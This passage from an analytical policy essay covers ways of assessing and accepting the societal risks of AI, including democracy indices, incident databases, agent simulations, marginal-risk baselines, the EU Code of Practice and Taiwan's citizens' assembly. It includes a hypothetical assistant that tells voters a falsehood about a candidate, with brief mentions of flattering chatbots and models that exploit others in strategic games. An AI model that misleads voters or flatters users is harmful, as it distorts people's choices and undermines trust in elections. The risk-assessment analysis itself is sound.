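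The best-known early example is a Canadian inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. Thomas Berger, the judge in charge, took evidence in 35 communities from about 1,000 people, many of them Indigenous residents who described what hunting, fishing and the land meant to them. In 1977 he recommended delaying the pipeline for ten years so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first. Berger treated a way of life as something a project could damage, and he judged the possible damage serious enough to justify a delay.

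The same approach could work when an institution introduces AI in a particular place. Suppose a county wants to replace the staffed advice desks in 20 village libraries with AI kiosks. The kiosks answer more questions correctly and never close. But interviews show that 60 of the 200 people who visit a typical desk each week come mainly for the company, so across the county 1,200 people would lose a regular conversation. Testing the kiosks' answers would not reveal this loss, and neither would a rights assessment, because people have no right to conversation with library staff. The county might decide to keep the desks open two mornings a week.

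Social impact assessment is harder to apply to a chatbot that anybody can download than to a pipeline. Assessors know which communities a pipeline will pass through, so they can visit them and compare them with others farther away. A popular chatbot reaches every town at about the same time, so assessors have no record of what communities were like before it and no unaffected communities to compare them with. The method would work better for a data centre, because it has a fixed location.

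The company that wants to build something often pays for the study, which is a familiar conflict of interest. Berger worked for the Canadian government and could hold hearings that the pipeline companies did not control.

### Democracy indices and trust surveys

Published ratings of democracy seem an obvious way to measure systemic harm. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, usually has at least five experts rate each country on many of its questions, such as how free the media are. It uses a statistical model to combine their answers and adjust for some experts being stricter than others. The results cover most of the world and go back well over a century, so they can show whether a country's institutions have weakened.

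A fall in a country's democracy score is not enough to show that AI caused it. Suppose the score falls from 0.80 to 0.76 out of 1 in the three years after chatbots become popular. In the same period, the country has a recession, a corruption scandal and a new government that puts pressure on judges. Every democracy acquired chatbots at nearly the same time, so researchers cannot easily compare the country with one that lacked them. Mentxaka and colleagues cite comparative research suggesting that the relationship between AI development and the quality of democracy depends on a country's political and institutional conditions. An average across countries could therefore hide harm in some and benefit in others.

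Experts' judgements may also reflect the mood of the time. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings of democracy with more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections. The ratings showed a worldwide decline, but the indicators showed little sign of one. Others reply that modern governments weaken democracy in subtle ways that only an expert would notice. If experts read a great deal about AI and disinformation, their ratings could fall even where AI had changed little.

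National scores are also too coarse to show many of the harms in dispute. The agency with 240,000 unread comments could end public consultation without visibly changing its country's score.

Surveys can measure trust directly, but detecting a small change takes a very large sample. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If AI lowered trust in parliament from 50% to 49%, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Even then, they would not know whether anything had got worse, since trust also fell when the city opened its housing decisions to appeal.

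Governments can assess AI's effects more reliably when they control how it is introduced. Weidinger and colleagues list staged release and pilot studies among the methods for evaluating systemic impact. For example, a ministry could introduce an AI benefits system in 40 randomly chosen districts in spring and in another 40 in autumn. In summer, it could survey residents to compare trust between the two groups, and check its records to see whether appeals had become slower or less successful. Because the districts were chosen at random, a recession or scandal would affect both groups alike and so would not be mistaken for an effect of the system.

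This design can also miss a national loss of confidence. If newspapers across the country report that the AI system is making mistakes, trust may fall in all 80 districts, and the comparison will show no difference. The design works best for effects that stay local, such as waiting times.

### What incident databases can count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Its entries include the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire and a crude 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to call for surrender. The video fooled few people for long, but the Ukrainian government had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. An assessor who looked only at what viewers believed would have missed this effect.

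Incident databases help show how things go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often. Suppose entries about elections rise from 50 to 100 a year while political use of AI grows fourfold. Recorded incidents per use would halve, but this may be partly because journalists lost interest in reporting them. To tell, researchers would need to know how many people used AI and what share of incidents reached the database, and they usually know neither.

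The database also works best for identifiable events that happen on a particular day, but it can include broader patterns. Another entry records researchers' finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 American election. No single recommendation would have been worth reporting, and researchers found the pattern only by comparing many users.

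Somebody would therefore have to decide in advance what to monitor in the overflowing consultation. The agency could report a near miss whenever comments stayed above 2,000 a day for a week, before any deadline had passed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that organisations share such near misses, which would let agencies learn from one another. A shared record could also show that ten agencies had reached their limits in the same season, which might point to a common cause.

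### Simulations with many AI agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want to use simulations to test institutions before the damage happens. Researchers would give many AI agents the roles of citizens, campaigners and officials, then change the conditions. They could find the volume of submissions at which a consultation stops giving officials useful information, or see how the range of opinions changes when most citizens use the same model.

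Simple arithmetic is enough to show, without AI, that the agency's backlog begins at 2,000 comments a day. Simulated citizens become useful when people react to one another. If commenters learn that most comments go unread, each has a reason to send several, which makes the backlog worse. How much worse depends on how many people do this, which can't be worked out by arithmetic.

AI agents used to simulate a public may not react as real people would. In some experiments they have behaved much as human participants did, but they also inherit the biases of the models behind them. Language models tend to produce less varied ideas than people do, so a simulated public may agree too much or all react in the same way. Some models lean politically in one direction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite evidence that advanced models often exploit others in strategic games instead of cooperating,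 which could make simulated citizens more selfish than real ones.

Suppose 20% of the people behind the 240,000 unread comments would send another, but 80% of the simulated people do, because agents built on one model tend to reason alike. The real agency would face another 48,000 comments, or 24 days' work. The simulation would predict 192,000, or 96 days' work, which might lead the agency to close the consultation to protect itself. Running the simulation a thousand times would not correct the error, since every run would have the same bias.

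Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that simulated participants were still too experimental to support responsible decisions about AI. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a more capable model may behave no more like an ordinary commenter, or even less like one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues advise checking simulations against real events. The agency could give the agents the opening conditions of a consultation it held five years ago and compare the results with its records. If the simulation predicted three times as many repeat comments as people sent, the agency would know not to close its next consultation based on a forecast from that simulation.

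## Deciding whether a societal risk is acceptable

Deciding whether to accept the risk of an agency backlog requires judgment, even with a perfect forecast. Assessors must decide what to compare the backlog with, how much responsibility each company bears for it, and whether the benefits make up for it. Two assessors with the same evidence can therefore reach opposite verdicts.

### Choosing the baseline

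Developers usually assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Possible baselines include human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models and estimates the risk there largely from historical frequencies. This method suits cyberattacks, which have a long record, but there is much less data on how often disinformation decided elections before language models existed.

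*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes AI models already on the market. One reason to include them is that, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, a model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply adds little risk. But the baseline then rises with every release. If ten releases in a row each mislead another 50,000 voters, each is judged on its own 50,000, although the total reaches 500,000. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that people can gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal. An assessor can guard against this by reporting both the risk the model adds today and the risk all models together have added since a fixed date.

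The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, also allows a developer to use an older model as a baseline. A model released before the chapter came out can count as a "safe reference model" without the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can then skip outside evaluation if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and nothing else suggests a materially greater risk. Equal scores are less reassuring for effects on elections or friendships, because a model no more capable than the last one could have 50 times as many users.

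### How much to blame on one company

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the idea of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risk-taking. A commenter replied that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Marginal risk can be much smaller than that. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster, the total risk would be 99.2%. Without one of them, it would still be 96%, so each could say it added only 3.2 percentage points.

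For the ten writing assistants that together left an agency with 240,000 unread comments, the answer depends on the method:

- If only one assistant existed, it would cause no backlog.
- If one of the ten disappeared, the backlog would shrink by 27,000.
- If the ten companies split the blame equally, each would be responsible for 24,000.

The total is the right figure for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, because the agency has to cope with all the comments at once. Dividing the total equally among the companies may be a fair way to decide who pays for extra staff, but it does not predict what would happen if one company withdrew.

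### Benefits to one person, harms to another

Standards differ on whether to include benefits in the definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, counts opportunities as well as losses, while ISO/IEC's safety guide counts only harm. Benefits still matter to a safety decision because people tolerate risks to gain something.

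Weighing benefits against harms is difficult when they fall on different people. A father's enjoyment of his chatbot does not make up for the hour his daughter loses with him. An assessor should therefore record gains and losses separately for each group. Benefits to one group can justify harm to another only if the people harmed are compensated or had a fair say in the decision, and some rights should not be traded even then.

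A safeguard can also move harm from one group to another. Taiwan made Meta verify the identity of every advertiser on its platforms. Meta's systems then showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). According to one document, the harm would move too. Ziosi and colleagues do not count transferring a risk as reducing it, so an assessor who looked only at Taiwan would overstate the benefit.

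### Reversibility and uncertain estimates

The Code lists difficulty of reversal among the features that make a systemic risk worse. Reversal should mean undoing the harm, which may be much harder than changing the software. A company can change its chatbot in a day so that it stops flattering users, but two sisters who quarrelled on its advice may not speak for years.

A repairable harm can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. For example, evidence that a chatbot misled voters is of little use to the losing candidate if it emerges after the deadline for challenging the result.

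Sometimes the estimate is too uncertain to use, as with the earlier range of 0.16% to 13% for the chance that an AI system would damage a parliament. The Code cites the precautionary principle for cases where the science does not allow a complete assessment. The principle alone gives little guidance, because almost any popular product could conceivably damage a democracy.

The minister can check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Keeping records and releasing the system to a small group first might be justified even at 0.16%, while a ban might be justified only near 13%. The minister could require both safeguards immediately and fund research into the most uncertain step before deciding on a ban.

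### The EU Code's acceptance criteria

Companies that sign the Code have to say in advance how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, they normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For harmful manipulation, one tier might be persuading people as well as a professional canvasser, and the next might be planning and running a whole campaign of deception.

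Developers must use tiers for the four compulsory risks. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a developer that identified a systemic risk to democratic processes could require that at most 1 in 1,000 of its model's answers about how to vote be wrong.

The developer then has to add a safety margin in case its tests contain mistakes, the model later improves or people get around its safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

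The company chooses its own limit on acceptable risk, but by the time of release it normally has to send a report to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office. In the report, the company must justify its decision, list the conditions under which the justification would fail, and say whether outsiders influenced the decision.

Tiers fit some societal risks poorly. A model's ability to persuade stays the same when its audience grows from 10,000 people to 10 million, but the danger to an election grows. Under the Code, developers may include estimates of risk in their tiers but don't have to. Those estimates could account for the size of the audience.

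### Institutional Safety Levels

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose rules, called Institutional Safety Levels, for the institutions that use AI. A public body would have to add specified safeguards whenever it gave AI a more consequential job.

In one example, a court first uses AI to draft internal research memos. If it later uses AI to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records of the AI's reasoning, have a person approve each decision, and provide a way to appeal. Uses with even greater impact, such as drafting legally binding text, would need an outside audit or advance permission.

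This approach is useful when nobody can estimate the harm well. For example, a court knows whether it uses AI to recommend bail, even if it can't predict how many recommendations will be unfair. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want institutions to lean towards requiring the safeguards when they can't reliably measure an AI system's capabilities.

The safeguards could still become a formality. A judge who has to review 60 recommendations in a six-hour day has six minutes for each and may approve nearly all of them. The rule would need to limit the number of cases per judge as well as require a signature. The levels would apply only to public bodies, so they would not cover a private chatbot that voters consult.

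### Who is entitled to set the limit

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should decide what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and that no major jurisdiction has yet done so. It cites aviation, where experts agreed on a limit of one in a billion. Everyone already agreed that a plane crash was a failure, but people disagree about which kinds of political influence are failures, so expertise alone cannot determine an acceptable failure rate for them.

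A company that decides whether a societal risk is acceptable exercises the kind of unaccountable power that critics worry about. If it decides that criticism of voting machines damages trust in elections, its chatbot may discourage a legitimate argument among millions of people who cannot vote the company out. Companies do not always explain their limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Microsoft promised to keep risks at an "acceptable level" without using risk modelling to justify that level.

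Voters can remove a government, but the risk of losing office gives ministers their own conflict of interest. They may treat a chatbot's criticism of their record as a threat to democracy and overlook chatbot bias in their favour.

An independent regulator has less to gain from an election and can employ specialists, but companies may mislead it. Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library to judge how well it was tackling scams. According to Reuters, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted suspicious results, aiming to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta replied that this was not misleading because it had also removed those ads from its platforms. Even so, a regulator that relied on those searches would have underestimated the remaining problem.

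Courts hear both sides, give reasons and can rule against a government. But they usually act only when someone brings a case, and a voter whose chance of choosing a candidate rose by half a percentage point has little evidence of harm to present.

The members of a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, have no seats to defend and share the risks they discuss. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that AI regulators should have to adopt an assembly's recommendations or explain publicly why not.

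### What Taiwan's assembly did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present Taiwan's 2024 assembly as a successful response to deepfake advertising. The official account, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes a broader discussion of how large platforms should use AI to address false information. The government sent 200,000 random text messages, received 1,760 valid replies, and selected participants to match the population by sex, age and region. On 23 March, 44 groups met online, 12 of which consisted of digital practitioners. About 88% of participants had a college or graduate degree, so people with less education had little say.

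Participants knew slightly more by the end and had become more cautious about several rules:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspending AI systems that break information standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

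An ordinary opinion poll would have found overwhelming support for disclosing algorithms, but that support fell by a third after an afternoon of discussion. This is a good reason to let people hear the arguments before asking them to set a limit.

The assembly's effect is less clear. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time and one of Guzman Piedrahita's co-authors, has said that its ideas became law two months later. The ministry is more careful, saying that the results matched a fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. The act took effect on 31 July 2024, according to the ministry's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. It requires large platforms to verify advertisers and to remove or restrict fraudulent ads within 24 hours of an official notice (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify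 financial advertisers.

The ads became much rarer. The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation caused the 94% fall in impersonation ads. In *United Against Fraud* (2026), it reported that weekly detections had fallen 98%, from a peak of 38,139 in 2024 to about 670 in June 2026. Measuring from the worst week makes the fall look larger, and the law was not the only cause. The ministry has also credited its own AI scanning, according to the Taipei Times. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by at most 29%.

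The ministry also commissioned the assembly, and participants' trust in the ministry rose by about 9 points. The rise may reflect a well-run event, but a government can influence an assembly's answers by choosing its questions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours such projects, acknowledges that AI-assisted deliberation has worked in carefully designed settings but does not yet work reliably elsewhere.

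Dividing the job among several institutions would probably work best. An assembly could recommend a limit, parliament could adopt it or explain why not, an independent regulator could check whether companies stay within it, and courts could hear appeals.

### A hypothetical election assistant

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and 2 million of them consult a general-purpose AI assistant before an election. The assistant wrongly tells them that the opposition candidate once voted to cut pensions. As a result, one user in 100 switches from the opposition candidate to the governing party's candidate. Each of these 20,000 switches changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 40,000. The governing party's candidate wins by 50,000 votes and would have won by 10,000 without the mistake.

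Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that conclusion:

| What changes | Shift in the margin | Did the mistake decide the election? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | No |
| 1.5 users in 100 switch | 60,000 | Yes |
| 3 million voters use the assistant | 60,000 | Yes |
| The 20,000 stay at home instead of switching | 20,000 | No |
| Half of the 20,000 would have switched anyway because of false newspaper reports | 20,000 | No |
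| Another mistake sends 15,000 users the other way | 10,000 | No |
| A rival assistant with 2 million other users makes the same mistake | 80,000 | Yes, together with the rival's |

The result would be a tie if 1.25 users in 100 switched. Experiments on covert persuasion are not nearly precise enough to distinguish this rate from 1 in 100.

If two companies' assistants make mistakes that shift votes in the same direction, each company could truthfully say that correcting its own mistake would not have changed the winner, even though correcting both would have. If the mistakes shift votes in opposite directions, the margin barely moves, but 35,000 people have still voted based on something false, and the second mistake does not help the people misled by the first.

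The developer has to decide before the election, when nobody knows the margin. Suppose polls suggest that, without the mistake, the result could be anything from a 500,000-vote win for one candidate to a 500,000-vote win for the other, with every margin equally likely. A 40,000-vote shift in the margin then has a 4% chance of changing the winner. If parliament, on an assembly's advice, has set a limit of 1% for all assistants combined, and this assistant is the only one in use, it fails because 4% exceeds the limit.

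The developer makes the assistant check candidates' records against official sources. It doesn't block all questions about the election, because 300,000 users would lose an easy way to find their polling station. Tests suggest the checks prevent nine out of ten switches, and the chance of changing the winner falls to 0.4%. Even if the true chance were twice as high, at 0.8%, the assistant would still pass. Because the election result could stand for years, the regulator also requires daily checks until polling day.

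### The verdict under three definitions of safety

Without the fix, the verdict depends on what counts as a safety harm:

| Definition of safety | What the assessor counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm only | Nothing, unless the election leads to violence | Acceptable |
| Physical and psychological harm | The distress of voters who learn that the assistant misled them | Probably acceptable, if the distress is mild |
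| All harms | The 20,000 votes changed by a falsehood, and the 4% chance of changing the winner | Unacceptable |

With the fix, the assistant passes under all three definitions. The choice of definition therefore determines whether safety rules require the developer to make the fix.

Other laws might require it, depending on the country and the product. If the country were in the EU, the Digital Services Act's election duties would apply only if the assistant belonged to a very large platform or search engine, or counted as one. The AI Act's strict rules for election systems would not apply, because nobody built the assistant to influence votes. The Code would let the developer disregard the risk if older models made the same mistake. It also requires companies to report serious harm to mental health within 15 days, but mild annoyance at a chatbot would not qualify. In some countries the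 candidate could sue over the false claim, though probably too late to help before the vote.

The definition would matter less if the developer had planted the claim on purpose, because the Code's analysis of manipulation, the AI Act's delayed rules for election systems and national election law might all cover the lie. The definition would matter more for a companion chatbot whose contented users gradually lose touch with their friends, because few other laws would require anyone to assess that loss.
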